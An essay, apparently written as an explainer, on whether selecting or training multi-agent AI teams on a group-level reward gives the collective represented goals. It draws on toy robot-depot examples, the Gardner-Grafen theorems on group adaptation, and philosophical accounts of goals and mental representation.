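# Whether a group-level maximand would give an AI collective goals of its own

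## The question and the terms it needs

Developers now run AI models in teams. Many copies of one model, or several different models, divide a task, message one another and return a single result. *Avalon-M1* (Zarov, Course and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI had about 10,000 agents working at once in the group that produced the final proof for the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow.

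A *collective* is a set of agents considered as one candidate agent, and those agents are its *members*. Suppose someone selects or trains a collective as a whole until it behaves like a single agent maximizing one quantity. Does the collective then have a goal, or does it only appear to have one?

The question matters for AI safety because of *misalignment*, in which a system pursues or produces outcomes that its designers or users did not intend. Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026), in *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, worry that several simple AI systems might inadvertently form a collective agent whose capabilities and goals differ from those of every member. Their account of agency is behavioural, so they count a group as a collective agent when treating its joint actions as rational and goal-directed successfully predicts what the group does. That may be all a forecaster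 needs, but it leaves open what, if anything, inside the group corresponds to "goals". This matters because a team running a well-tuned routine may well go wrong in different ways from a team that holds a target and steers towards it.

### Agents, policies and rewards

To illustrate the terms, suppose ten robots serve two parcel depots. Each robot clears up to 10 parcels an hour. Sixty parcels an hour arrive at depot A and 40 at depot B.

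In machine learning, an *agent* is anything that takes in observations and acts on them, such as the robots here or a copy of a language model. Its *policy* is the rule that determines what it does next, given what it has observed. A *reward* is a number that scores the result. The ten robots share one reward, the number of parcels the whole team clears in an hour, and no robot has a score of its own.

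With k robots at depot A and the rest at depot B, the reward is

min(10k, 60) + min(10(10 − k), 40).

Five robots at each depot clear 50 + 40 = 90 parcels and leave ten at A. Seven at A and three at B also clear 90, because A has one more robot than it needs. Only six at A and four at B clear all 100.

The *training objective* is the quantity that a training procedure adjusts policies to increase. *LangMARL* (2026) gives the standard form for a cooperative team. Every member has its own policy, all members receive a common reward r at each time step t, and the procedure looks for the policies with the highest value of

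J = E[Σ γᵗ rₜ].

E stands for the average over random outcomes, and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. If γ is 0.9, a parcel cleared two steps from now is worth 0.81 of a parcel cleared now.

The robots in this set-up do not need to know about the reward. The training procedure uses the score to change the policy, and each robot acts on the resulting policy. The claim that the robots want to clear parcels therefore needs an argument beyond the fact that we trained them to maximize the number cleared.

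### Selection, fitness and superorganisms

Biologists have studied a similar question for more than a century. *Natural selection* is the process in which heritable variations associated with greater survival and reproduction accumulate in a population. *Fitness* is success in surviving and reproducing. Darwin argued that organisms will therefore appear designed to maximize their fitness. Gardner (2017) defends this argument in *The purpose of adaptation* but cautions that apparent design does not imply perfection. For example, the workings of a broken watch still show that somebody made it for a purpose.

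A whole group that looks designed in this way is called a *superorganism*, though biologists have used the word loosely. Twyman and Gardner (2026), in *A formal theory of group-level adaptation for obligate eusociality*, trace it to the entomologist Wheeler, who in 1911 applied it to insect colonies whose members belong to physically distinct castes, such as queens and workers. Later writers stretched it to cover any group for which selection between groups overwhelms selection within the group. Gardner's example is the Portuguese man-of-war, which resembles a single jellyfish but is a colony of clonally related units. There is essentially no genetic variation among the units for selection within the colony to act on.

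Gardner and Grafen (2009), in *Capturing the superorganism*, use *maximand* for the quantity in a maximization problem. A *group-level maximand* is then the quantity that selection or training shapes a group's traits or behaviour to maximize, such as a colony's fitness or the robots' parcel count. Gardner and Grafen describe the social group as "a purposeful being with its own agenda", but their "group as maximizing agent" analogy is mathematical. It consists of the traits a group could have and a function that ranks those traits by the group's expected reproductive success, and it doesn't refer to states inside a colony. They also distinguish group selection, which changes gene frequencies, from group adaptation, which involves optimization, because their theorems allow the step from selection to adaptation only in rather special circumstances.

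Two definitions keep the appearance of purpose apart from the possession of a goal:

- A *design-like pattern* consists of traits or behaviour that fit an end because selection or training shaped them, whether or not anything in the system represents that end.
- A *represented goal* is an internal state that stands for an outcome and steers behaviour towards it.

A stag's antlers are a design-like pattern. The philosopher Okasha (2022) points out in *Goal Attributions in Biology* that it makes sense to ask what they are for, but not what their goal is. Okasha also describes one possible mechanism for represented goals, in which a system has an inner state that represents the goal, compares it with its actual state, and alters the actual state accordingly. The representation need not be conscious.

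A system can have both a design-like pattern and a goal it represents. Selection may well produce animals that represent their goals, because such animals did better than their rivals. But the pattern alone does not show that a system represents a goal.

### Two routes to a group-level maximand

An engineer can give a collective a group-level maximand by breeding it. The engineer makes many groups that differ from one another, scores each group as a whole, copies the high scorers more often than the low scorers, adds small random changes and repeats. In the experiments of *Evolution of Self-Organized Task Specialization in Robot Swarms*, 100 groups of four robots went through 2,000 generations on a computer cluster. A group's fitness was the number of items it brought back to a nest in 5,000 seconds, and the chance of copying its control program was proportional to that number.

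Selecting whole teams was common well before that. *Genetic Team Composition and Level of Selection in the Evolution of Cooperation* (Waibel, Keller and Floreano, 2009) reports that most studies of the time gave all the agents in a team the same control rules and selected behaviour at the team level. This arrangement resembles the man-of-war. If every member runs the same rules, selection has no variants to act on within the team.

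Engineers can also apply selection to how a team of language models is organized, without changing its members. *Self-Organizing Agent Teams Learn to Reason Together* (2026) starts with a fixed team of three models and 15 problems from a mathematics competition. One member reads the transcripts and results of earlier attempts, picks a strategy to build on, and proposes changes to the roles, the phases of work and the rule for combining answers. The search produces a bank of ten strategies, which is frozen before the evaluation.

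Copying successful individuals within a population differs from selecting among groups. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (2026) simulates 512 users running AI assistants that play games in groups of 4 or 64, and less successful users imitate more successful ones. The makeup of a group affects how well an assistant does, but users copy successful individuals, so an assistant that prospers at its group's expense could still spread.

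The other way is to train on a shared reward. Jha, Faria and colleagues (2026), in *s³*, train teams of four copies of a small language model, with no leader and no assigned roles. The members work at the same time and decide for themselves when to send or read messages. For each problem the procedure runs eight separate team attempts and gives each attempt the reward

R = S × (1 − 0.25 × share of the token allowance spent),

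where S is 1 if at least one member reaches the right answer and 0 otherwise. (A token is a word or a piece of a word.) A team that succeeds on half its allowance earns 0.875. The procedure then subtracts the average of the eight rewards from each attempt's reward, divides by their spread, and assigns the resulting number, the *advantage*, to every token that every member of that team wrote. A positive advantage makes the same output likelier in similar circumstances, and a negative one makes it less likely. A member that sat idle through most of a winning attempt gets the same advantage on its few tokens as the member that found the answer. Over many problems, training reinforces whatever separates winning teams from losing ones.

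The choice of maximand is a design decision that matters. Jha and colleagues reward the team's best outcome. Adding up the members' successes would make a team score higher just for being larger, and averaging them would encourage each member to solve the problem separately and then argue for its answer.

Zarov and colleagues apply the same idea to larger teams. A lead agent, the "CEO", can hire up to eight specialists. All of them run on one set of weights, the learned numbers that fix how a model behaves. Every token in the organization receives the same collective advantage, with no estimate of what any member contributed. The maximand is mostly the reward the team earns on its task, but it also includes a penalty for leaving hiring slots empty. Zarov and colleagues liken the shared weights to a gene pool, since training reinforces the specialist roles that succeed. The comparison is partly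 apt, because the result of the whole team decides what carries over to the next round whether an engineer breeds teams or trains them on a shared reward.

Neither route is sure to work. Jørgensen and colleagues describe two agents that share one payoff. The payoff is 1 if both choose option 0, 2 if both choose option 1, and 0 if they choose differently. If both have settled on option 0, neither can gain by switching alone, so the pair can stay at 1, while a single agent controlling both choices would take 2. So a shared reward does not by itself turn two agents into one maximizer.

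If one of the routes has nonetheless succeeded, the collective exists and behaves as a single agent maximizing the group-level quantity would. The remaining question is what this implies about its goals.

### Three teams with the same score

Three teams of ten robots have all reached the best split between the depots, by different means.

Every hour, the Fixed team sends robots 1 to 6 to depot A and robots 7 to 10 to depot B. No robot counts parcels, and no part of the team stores a target.

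The Lamp team has two lamps, one for each depot, which show how many parcels are arriving there. The robots divide between the depots in proportion to these numbers. If 60 parcels are arriving at A and 40 at B, six robots go to A and four to B. Unlike the Fixed team, these robots respond to their surroundings, but they keep no record of how many parcels they clear or ought to clear.

The Plan team keeps a shared record of the target, 100 parcels an hour. It compares its results with the record and reassigns robots when they fall short. In one example, it starts with five robots at each depot. In the first hour it clears 90 parcels and leaves a pile at A. It then moves one robot from B to A, clears 100 parcels in the next hour, and has no reason to move another.

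If selection or training produced these teams, the split of six and four is a design-like pattern in all three. The Plan team also has an obvious candidate for a represented goal in its record, which serves as the inner state that, in Okasha's mechanism, a system compares with its actual state. The Lamp team is the most likely to mislead an observer. Its closest natural parallel may be the *Portia* spider, which takes long detours around obstacles to reach its prey and seems to survey the ground before it sets out. Okasha reports that experiments found no planning. The spider follows a rule of thumb about horizontal lines in its field of vision, and the rule happens to trace the most direct route.

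All three teams score 100, so no one can tell from the score alone which team earned it. Further training wouldn't favour any of them either. If eight attempts each clear 100 parcels, every reward equals the average, so every advantage in the calculation in *s³* is zero and the policies don't change. Similarly, under selection among groups, three teams of equal fitness would leave equal numbers of copies on average.

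Real rewards may also depend on the means a team uses. Jha and colleagues reduce a successful team's reward as it uses more tokens, so a team that sent messages to keep a record would earn slightly less than one that got the same result without messages. The depot reward counts only parcels, so an investigator would have to change the arrivals or look inside the robots to find out which team is which.

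## What the theorems about group adaptation prove

The theorems about group adaptation have the same limitation as the depot score, which could not separate the Fixed, Lamp and Plan teams. The theorems look like better evidence that a group has goals because they connect natural selection to the mathematics economists use for agents with aims.

### The maximization problem

The biologist Alan Grafen took the *optimization program* from economics. It has three parts:

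- a strategy s, which is what the agent does
- a set S of all the strategies open to the agent
- an objective function F, which gives each strategy a number, with higher numbers for better strategies

A strategy s* is optimal if F(s*) ≥ F(a) for every strategy a in S. For the two depots, s is the number of robots at depot A, S contains the numbers from 0 to 10, and F(s) is the number of parcels the team clears in an hour. F(6) is 100 and F is lower for every other strategy, so s* is 6.

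An optimization program states a problem, which the agent may or may not solve. A team that keeps five robots at each depot faces the same program as a team that splits its robots optimally. Gardner and Grafen write that the program establishes "the idea of a goal, purpose or function, without implying optimality". Their "goal" is the function F, which a modeller can write down without examining the inside of any robot, whereas a represented goal is a state inside the system.

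Gardner and Grafen build the analogy between a group and a maximizing agent by filling in this program with biological objects. The agent is the social group. Its strategy is the group's *phenotype*, or traits, written π, and the strategy set contains every phenotype a group could have. They choose the group's expected reproductive success, W(π), as the objective function. They call this choice "largely arbitrary", since the idea of a group as an agent does not require a particular objective.

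In their model, the members' genes fix the group's phenotype, and the phenotype fixes W. For simplicity they also treat phenotypes as hard-wired, though they note that one could add flexible behaviour. So the basic theorem is about groups like the Fixed team, which does the same thing every hour whatever arrives.

### Selection as a change in gene frequencies

The other half of the theory is Price's equation, named after George Price. In its general form it applies to any characteristic with a numerical value, and the examples in *Price's equation made clear* range from the size of an individual's antlers to its proclivity to altruism. Gardner and Grafen use a version that tracks genes in a population of M groups with N members each:

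E(Δp) = cov_I(wᵢ, pᵢ) + E_I[cov_J(wᵢⱼ, pᵢⱼ)]

The symbols are:

- i labels a group and j labels a member of it.
- pᵢⱼ is a member's genetic score. In the simplest case it is 1 if the member carries a certain gene and 0 if not, so the average score p is the gene's frequency.
- wᵢⱼ is a member's expected number of surviving offspring, on a scale where the population average is 1.
- pᵢ and wᵢ are the averages of these numbers within group i.
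- cov_I is the covariance across groups, which is positive when groups with high scores also have high fitness. cov_J is the covariance among the members of one group.
- E_I is the average over groups, and E(Δp) is the change in p over one generation, averaged over chance outcomes.

Suppose a gene makes its carriers help their group at some cost to themselves. Group 1 has three carriers, who leave 1.2 offspring each, and one non-carrier, who leaves 1.4. Group 2 has one carrier, who leaves 0.6, and three non-carriers, who leave 0.8 each. Group 1 averages 1.25 offspring and Group 2 averages 0.75, so the covariance between carrier frequency and average fitness across groups is +0.0625. Carriers do worse than non-carriers within both groups, and the average covariance there is −0.0375. The sum is +0.025, so the gene's frequency rises from 0.5 to 0.525. A biologist who looked only at group fitness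 would overestimate the change, and could get its direction wrong if helping cost the carriers more.

Gardner and Grafen therefore look for cases in which the within-group part of the equation is zero. In *clonal groups* the members are genetically identical, so pᵢⱼ does not vary inside a group. Under *repression of competition* the members may differ genetically but all have the same expected reproductive success, so wᵢⱼ does not vary. Policing by honeybee workers comes close to this. In both cases the equation shrinks to

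E(Δp) = cov_I(wᵢ, pᵢ), with wᵢ = W(πᵢ) / W̄,

where W̄ is the average of W over all groups. The function W now appears both in the maximization problem and in the equation for selection, and every proof uses that link.

A related theorem of Gardner shows that natural selection raises average group fitness by an amount equal to the heritable variance in that fitness when, and only when, there is no selection within groups. Because a variance cannot be negative, selection in this case can only push average group fitness up. The increase requires heritable differences between groups, but it does not require anything inside a group to represent W.

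### Six correspondences

Gardner and Grafen state their results with two phrases. There is *scope for selection* if some gene's frequency has an expected change. There is *potential for positive selection* if at least one new genetic variant would spread when rare. For clonal groups they prove six correspondences:

- **I. If all groups are optimal, there is no scope for selection.** Every wᵢ equals 1, and a quantity that never varies has zero covariance with everything.
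- **II. If all groups are optimal, there is no potential for positive selection.** A group with a new variant can at best equal the others.
- **III. If all groups are equally suboptimal, there is no scope for selection.** Their fitness is poor but equal, so every wᵢ is again 1.
- **IV. If all groups are equally suboptimal, there is potential for positive selection.** Some genotype produces the best group phenotype, and groups made of it would leave more offspring than the rest.
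- **V. If groups differ in how good their phenotypes are, there is scope for selection.** The expected change in each gene's frequency equals its covariance with the group's relative fitness, W(πᵢ)/W̄.
- **VI. If there is neither scope for selection nor potential for positive selection, every group is optimal.** By V the groups cannot differ, and by IV they cannot all be equally bad.

Suppose every team in a population of clonal robot teams sends five robots to depot A and five to depot B, and clears 90 parcels. By III, nothing changes while all the teams are alike. By IV, a program that sends six robots to A and four to B would spread if someone introduced it. By VI, every team must clear 100 parcels for the population to be at equilibrium with no possible variant able to spread.

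Under repression of competition, I, II, III and V still hold, but IV and VI fail. Suppose a team improves only if one robot carries new program X and another carries new program Y, and neither program helps alone. When both are rare, they almost never end up in the same team, so neither spreads. The population can therefore stay below the optimum. A clonal team avoids this problem because one variant is enough to set the whole team's phenotype.

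This failure may be due more to the model than to groups. Okasha and Paternotte (2012), in *Group Adaptation, Formal Darwinism and Contextual Analysis*, point out that Grafen's proof for individual organisms assumes that mutation can produce any phenotype, even one that needs several mutations at once. They see no reason in principle not to make the same assumption for groups. Twyman and Gardner introduce whole variant groups into the population, as migration might, and suggest that this could restore all six correspondences under repression.

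In the general case, where group members differ genetically and can compete, Gardner and Grafen find that none of the six holds. No real species is entirely free of selection within groups, but they reply that biologists already accept similar idealizations for individual organisms. They recommend the group analogy only where selection within groups is negligible.

### Colonies with a queen and sterile workers

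The group members in Gardner and Grafen's model are interchangeable, so the model leaves out the insect colonies that gave superorganisms their name. Twyman and Gardner model such colonies in a paper published online in November 2025. Each colony has one queen, who reproduces, and N workers, who never do. Because only the queen passes on genes, the colony's genetic score is the same as hers, and there is no selection within the colony.

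They consider three cases: the queen's genes alone determine the colony's phenotype, the workers' genes alone do, or both do. All six correspondences hold in all three cases, but when workers have some control, V may be true only in an empty sense. Imagine workers whose genes make a colony better at finding food, and a queen who is unrelated to them. The colony raises more young, but the young are no likelier than others to carry the workers' genes, so selection has no effect on those genes. Under worker control, the change due to selection is a product:

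effect of the workers' genes on colony fitness × relatedness between queen and workers × genetic variance among queens

If the effect is 0.4 and the variance 0.25, a relatedness of 0.5 gives a change of 0.05, a relatedness of 0.1 gives 0.01, and a relatedness of zero gives no change. V still holds at zero, since the equation correctly predicts no change. Under shared control, the same condition applies to the workers' contribution, but selection can act on the queen's genes whatever the relatedness. Under queen control, relatedness doesn't matter.

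So relatedness can fall a long way in an established colony of this kind before selection stops favouring fitter colonies. Twyman and Gardner use this result to help explain why queens in such species have often evolved to mate with several males. Multiple mating lowers relatedness in the colony, but it may benefit the queen if it lets her produce a larger workforce.

The model requires fully sterile workers and a single queen, a combination biologists have described only in some stingless bees and some ants. If workers can lay eggs or a colony has two queens, selection acts within the colony and all six correspondences fail.

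### Why the theorems do not imply a represented goal

Suppose that all the assumptions hold and a group really does maximize its fitness. The argument that this does not give it a represented goal has three premises:

1. The theorems relate a group's traits, its fitness and the frequencies of its genes, and they contain no other terms about the group.
2. Groups with different internal workings can have the same traits and the same fitness.
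3. Whether a group represents a goal depends on its internal workings, because a represented goal is by definition an internal state.

Two groups can therefore both meet the theorems' assumptions even when only one of them represents a goal. A theorem's conclusion must hold in every case that meets its assumptions, so these theorems cannot prove that a group represents a goal.

The robot teams provide such a pair. Let an engineer breed teams in which all ten robots carry copies of one program, and copy programs in proportion to the team's score. These are clonal groups, and the six correspondences apply. In a population of Fixed teams that all clear 100 parcels, every team is optimal, no program has an expected change in frequency, and no new program can do better. Replace all the Fixed teams with Plan teams, and every part of that description is still true. The Plan team stores a target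 and the Fixed team does not. (Training on a shared reward lies outside the theorems, because it adjusts the policies directly and no gene frequencies change.)

The second premise is the most open to attack, because of the word "traits". Twyman and Gardner count all of a colony's morphology, physiology and behaviour as its phenotype. By that definition, a stored record is itself a trait, and the Fixed and Plan teams have different phenotypes. But the theorems rank phenotypes only by W. If several phenotypes share the highest value, they are all optimal, and the theorems give no reason to expect the one with the record.

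A more demanding environment could break the tie, but not necessarily in favour of the team with a represented goal. Suppose that arrivals at the two depots swap every ten hours. The Fixed team clears 100 parcels an hour in one period and 80 in the next, an average of 90. The Plan team moves one robot an hour, so (ignoring any backlog) it clears 80 and then 90 in the first two hours after a swap and 100 an hour after that, an average of 97. The Lamp team reads the new numbers at once and always clears 100. Selection would therefore favour the Lamp team, which stores no target. If the lamps were unreliable, the Plan team could well win.

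In both versions, we learn about the winner's internal states from facts about the depots and about which teams were available. A modeller has to supply those facts before applying the theorems. Anyone arguing from selection to a represented goal therefore needs the extra premise that no available system without such a goal does as well in that environment. That premise may sometimes be true, but one has to establish it case by case.

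The queen-control case raises a further difficulty about whose goal it would be. Twyman and Gardner treat the workers in this case as "a mere extension of the queen's phenotype", much as one might treat her wings, and their result effectively recovers Grafen's older result for a single organism. W and the predicted changes in gene frequency are the same whether we call the colony or the queen the agent. So even if we knew that something in the nest represented a goal, we couldn't use the theorem to tell whether the goal belonged to the colony or to one member. Twyman and Gardner say that this is a toy model and not a realistic picture of a colony, but a counterexample to an inference only has to be possible.

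Single genes are perhaps the clearest counterexample. Gardner and Welch prove the same six correspondences for them in *A formal theory of the selfish gene* (2011). Their agent is a physical scrap of nucleic acid, and its strategy is the phenotype it encodes. Its objective is its own fitness or, if genes affect one another, its *inclusive fitness*, which also counts its effects on others, weighted by relatedness. If the correspondences implied a represented goal, a scrap of nucleic acid would have one. Gardner and Welch describe agency here as a metaphor that helps to predict a system that "contains no intentionality of any kind".

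Gardner and Grafen, who proved these theorems, call their construction an analogy, and they explain individual adaptation by saying that organisms "appear contrived as if towards some purpose". Sober and Wilson, in *Adaptation and Natural Selection revisited* (2011), dispute their claim that policing cannot be a group adaptation. Gardner and Grafen argue that policing has to be in place before a group becomes a superorganism, and Sober and Wilson answer that selection between groups can operate before any superorganism exists. But Sober and Wilson, too, call a trait an adaptation to make a claim about its history, that it evolved because of what it did. They write that talk of individuals "trying" to maximize fitness "can't be taken literally", though it is often useful for prediction.

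### Does a different reading of the theorems help?

"No scope for selection" means that no gene has an expected change in frequency. Okasha and Paternotte distinguish an *actual* reading, which counts only genes present in the population, from a *possible* reading, which counts every conceivable assignment of genetic scores to individuals, including scores for neutral mutations that no individual carries yet. They examine correspondences I to V, since VI follows from IV and V.

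The choice affects which groups look most like agents. On the actual reading, clonal groups satisfy all five correspondences, but groups with repressed competition can violate V. For example, a population might contain equal numbers of three kinds of group, AAAA, AABB and BBBB, where each letter is a member's genotype. Members of the mixed groups have a fitness of 1.2, and everyone else has 0.9. The groups differ in fitness, but no gene changes in frequency, because A loses as much through the AAAA groups as B loses through the BBBB groups, and A and B do equally well in the mixed groups.

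On the possible reading, repressed groups satisfy all five correspondences (if one accepts Okasha and Paternotte's view of IV), but clonal groups can violate I and III. For example, one member of each clonal pair might get more food and leave 1.2 offspring while its twin leaves 0.8. All the pairs would do equally well, and no existing gene would change in frequency. But a neutral mutation that happened to occur in the well-fed members would spread, so there is scope for selection. Okasha and Paternotte prove that on this reading the five correspondences hold exactly when members of the same group have equal fitness.

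Neither reading supports the inference to a represented goal. The two readings differ over which genetic scores to test, and neither adds a term for what goes on inside a group. The bred population of Fixed teams also meets the conditions of both readings. All ten robots in a team carry the same program, and all ten copies are equally successful because the engineer copies them according to the team's score. So the correspondences hold on either reading for a team with no stored target.

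Okasha and Paternotte also propose a stricter standard, which comes closer to looking inside the group. It is based on the biologist George Williams's distinction between traits that evolved because they benefit the group and traits that merely happen to benefit it. A herd of deer, for example, may be fast only because each deer is fast. In such a case the correspondences could hold for the wrong reason, without any integration in the group. Their test is to imagine genetic differences among the members of a group that had none, and to ask whether a member's own genes then affect its fitness when the group's makeup is held constant. If they do, the members were equally fit only because they happened to have the same genes.

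The Fixed team passes this test, even though it is a test of causes as well as frequencies. If one robot has a faulty program that sends it to the wrong depot, the team's score drops. The engineer then makes fewer copies of all ten programs, including the nine good ones, so the faulty robot does no worse than its teammates. The test detects that the robots share a common fate, which they can do without any record of how many parcels they ought to clear.

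## As-if goals and represented goals

Biologists often explain a trait by treating the organism as an agent with an aim, even when it has little or no mind. They may write that a worker honeybee eats other workers' eggs because it "wants" the queen's offspring reared instead. Okasha, who gives this example, adds that the bee doesn't really want anything, since its nervous system is too simple and its behaviour too rigid. The bee has an *as-if goal*, an end we ascribe to a system because doing so helps us explain or predict it, without making any claim about its internal states.

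The Fixed, Lamp and Plan teams all have as-if goals. An observer who assumes each team is trying to clear as many parcels as it can will correctly predict 100 an hour from all three, as long as nothing changes.

### Treating a product of selection as an agent

Okasha's book *Agents and Goals in Evolution* (2018) examines when this way of explaining is sound. According to Wilson's review, Okasha distinguishes treating something that evolved as an agent from treating natural selection itself as one. We do the first when we say a cactus grows spines to keep browsing animals away, and the second when we speak of Mother Nature choosing a design. Okasha accepts treating the cactus as an agent, within limits. Talk of Mother Nature is riskier because it encourages the mistaken idea that selection looks ahead and steers species towards perfection.

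People can make the same mistake about robots. A procedure for breeding robot teams only copies programs in proportion to their scores. Saying that it was "looking for" a team that clears parcels sounds almost literal because the engineer who uses it has a purpose.

Okasha's condition for treating an organism as an agent is *unity of purpose*: its parts must contribute to one overall end instead of working for conflicting ends. In biology, this means that the organism's various traits evolved because they contribute to its fitness. Okasha describes two real cases and an imaginary one in which unity partly breaks down:

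- Some males of the fruit fly *Drosophila pseudoobscura* carry an X chromosome with genes that prevent them from producing any sperm with a Y chromosome. These males make far fewer viable sperm. The trait evolved because it benefits the X chromosome, at the fly's expense.
- An ant with a liver fluke climbs a blade of grass every evening and clamps itself to the tip, where a sheep may swallow it. The fluke needs to get inside a sheep to complete its life cycle.
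- An imaginary mouse gene makes a mother kill any pups that lack a copy of it. The gene could spread, although the killing reduces the number of her surviving offspring.

Evolution explains each behaviour or trait, but a biologist would be wrong to ask what the fly, the ant or the mouse was trying to achieve.

Unity of purpose makes an as-if goal more than a figure of speech. Biologists can assign functions one trait at a time, but when they ascribe a goal to the whole organism, they also imply that its traits serve the same end, which may be false. Okasha thinks it is true of most organisms most of the time. It is true because of what the traits do and why they evolved, and Wilson points out that such facts are typically not psychological. A Fixed team of robots that an engineer has bred as a unit has excellent unity of purpose because every robot goes where it best serves the team's score,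 but none of the robots represents that score.

Okasha is stricter about groups, accepting only those that resemble superorganisms as agents, because members' selfish interests can undermine unity. Wilson doubts that the condition can separate agents from non-agents so sharply. In some flowering plants, genes in the mitochondria (the parts of a cell that supply its energy) make the plant male-sterile, which helps those genes to spread. Okasha says we can't regard the sterility as the plant's goal. Wilson answers that we could equally well say the plant tolerates it, since we still treat people as agents when they have a good deal of inner conflict. If unity comes in degrees, as Wilson argues, then the case for ascribing an as-if goal does too.

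### Judging the agent concept by its predictions

Gardner (2019), in *The agent concept is a scientific tool*, thinks that Okasha spends too long on whether organisms resemble agents. To Gardner, what matters is whether treating them as agents leads to hypotheses that biologists can test. Useful fictions are common in science. For example, biologists who study population cycles sometimes treat the number of rabbits as a complex number, even though its imaginary part doesn't represent any actual rabbits.

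Gardner finds the agent concept useful because it gives meaning to the word "optimum". A trait can only be best for some purpose, so a biologist who predicts an optimal trait has to specify an agent and its goal. Gardner adds that people are much better at solving logical problems when the problems are about agents with goals than when they are abstract.

Gardner, as in the earlier work with Grafen, accepts a group as the agent only where selection within the group is negligible. In a clonal group, what is best for the group is also best for each member. A white blood cell that engulfs a bacterium can therefore be described either as maximizing its own inclusive fitness or as part of the body's response to infection. Both descriptions lead to the same predictions, so Gardner considers them equally valid. Okasha disagrees, and would call the speed of a clonal herd an adaptation of each animal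 unless the trait is social in some way.

Gardner's tolerance is reasonable for someone who wants predictions. But predictive success, like the theorem about colonies under queen control, can't show whether a goal belongs to the group or to one of its members.

Other philosophers worry that this kind of talk is hard to stop. Peter Godfrey-Smith's 2009 book *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection* borrows the phrase "Darwinian paranoia" for the tendency to see reasons, plots and strategies behind every evolutionary outcome. Godfrey-Smith later gave an example in replying to Dennett, Sterelny and colleagues (2011), who had reviewed the book. In a model by Fletcher and Doebeli, some organisms carry gene A and others carry gene B. Each gene makes its carrier produce a chemical that helps neighbours but reduces the carrier's own fitness. No organism survives with both genes. If A carriers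 live beside B carriers, both genes spread, although carriers never help others with the same gene. A biologist who thought that altruism always needs a selfish beneficiary would fail to find one and wrongly predict that the altruism will disappear.

Godfrey-Smith admits that there is no argument in principle against defending agent talk on the purely pragmatic grounds that it has given good results. To challenge that defence, a critic has to show that agent talk gives bad results, as Veit (2021) tries to do in *Agential thinking*.

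Veit's main example is a bacterium, *Pseudomonas fluorescens*. Mutant cells that produce a kind of glue can form a mat at the surface of their broth, where there is more oxygen. Cells that don't make glue then arise in the mat, and their spread destroys it. Biologists called these cells "cheats" and thought of them as a problem for the group, but Rainey and Kerr suggested in 2010 that they could detach from a doomed mat and start new ones. Hammerschmidt and colleagues tested this idea in an experiment that began with 140 beakers, and found that groups whose life cycle included cheats became fitter than groups that had to purge them.

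Veit argues that the word "cheat" made this hypothesis harder to think of. It's unclear how much the word is to blame, especially since biologists did come up with the hypothesis and test it. But the danger is easy to see in the depots too, where an engineer who thinks of an idle robot as a shirker may remove it and only discover that it was a useful spare when another robot breaks down.

### What a represented goal requires

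Neither unity of purpose nor predictive success requires any particular state inside the system. A represented goal does, and it has four requirements:

- A *vehicle*, which is the physical or computational state that carries the representation. In the Plan team, this is the part of the shared memory that holds the number 100.
- A *content*, which is what the vehicle stands for. Here it is the outcome in which the team clears 100 parcels in an hour.
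- A role in selecting action. The Plan team compares its count with the number and moves robots when the count is too low. A number that no robot ever used would not be a goal.
- The possibility of error. The content has to stay the same when the world fails to match it. If only 70 parcels arrive, the Plan team falls short of 100, but 100 is still its target.

The possibility of error is a problem for theories that define goals by behaviour alone. Okasha mentions a salmon that heads for its home stream after the stream has dried up. The salmon will never reach its goal, so we can't identify the goal by where the salmon ends up.

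The philosopher Ernest Nagel defended a behavioural theory of goal-directedness in 1977. He thought that a goal-directed system can reach its goal from different starting points and by different routes, and that it compensates for disturbances. A marble in a bowl also rolls to the bottom from any side and returns when nudged, so Nagel added a condition to exclude such cases. Okasha doubts that any version of the theory can exclude them, pick out a single goal for each system, and also allow for goals that a system fails to reach.

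The biologist Ernst Mayr proposed instead that a goal-directed process has an endpoint and follows an evolved program. Okasha objects that a genome isn't really a program. This objection doesn't apply to robots, which do run programs, but Mayr's proposal still counts too many processes as goal-directed. The Fixed team's program specifies where each robot should go but not what the team should achieve. Nagel made a similar complaint about the knee reflex, which is programmed but doesn't seem to be directed at a goal.

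Even a thermostat meets the four requirements, because its setting stands for a temperature, helps to control the heating, and can differ from the room's actual temperature. So a represented goal need not be a desire.

A system can also represent things without representing a goal. In Carroll's interview *Samir Okasha on the Philosophy of Agency and Evolution*, Okasha imagines a microbe with an internal state that represents the amount of oxygen around it and helps determine what it does. (Okasha doesn't think real bacteria work like this.) Such a microbe might have no state that represents how much oxygen it should seek. The Lamp team seems similar. Its lamps represent how many parcels are arriving, but the team has no record of how many it should clear.

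### How a state comes to be about something

One family of theories would appeal to biological functions to explain why the number in the Plan team's memory stands for parcels, rather than for robots or nothing. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content*, these theories hold that what a mental state is about depends at least partly on functions, such as those of the systems that use it.

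Ruth Millikan developed one such theory in 1984. Papineau (2016), in *Teleosemantics*, explains it using monkeys' alarm calls. One monkey produces the call and another, the "consumer", responds to it. The consumer's behaviour determines what the call is about. If the listeners run up trees, and this helps them survive when there is a leopard, the call means that there is a leopard. A goal, by contrast, represents something the system is supposed to bring about, so for Millikan its content is the outcome that the consumer has the function of producing. In the Plan team, the consumer is the routine that reassigns robots. If engineers kept copying this routine because it raised the number of parcels cleared to the recorded number, the recorded number stands for parcels cleared.

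Fred Dretske's *Explaining Behavior* (1988) starts with the information that a state carries. Smoke carries information about fire but doesn't represent fire in Dretske's sense, because indicating fire isn't its job. An internal state acquires such a job when learning gives it control over behaviour *because* of what it indicates. Suppose a rat has a brain state that occurs when a light is on, and pressing a lever brings food only when the light is on. Learning can connect that state to pressing, and the state then represents the light.

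Nicholas Shea's *Representation in Cognitive Science* (2018) also uses information, but allows other relations between a system and the world, such as the match between a map's layout and a town's. Shea first looks for an outcome that the system produces reliably in varied conditions, and that natural selection, learning or the system's own survival has helped stabilize. The content of an internal state then depends on which of its relations to the world explains how the system achieves that outcome.

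These theories may differ on what the same state represents. Suppose the Plan team counts parcels by counting beeps from a scanner at the exit. Millikan's theory supports reading its record as 100 parcels, because parcels explain why engineers copied the routine. A theory that put more weight on what the counter detects might support reading it as 100 beeps.

Okasha gives a natural example of this problem: plankton that move up and down in the water as the light changes. Experimenters can show with artificial light that light is the main cue. But natural selection probably favoured the movement because of something that varies with light, such as the risk from predators. So one can reasonably say that the behaviour's goal is a certain level of light, while its function is to avoid predators.

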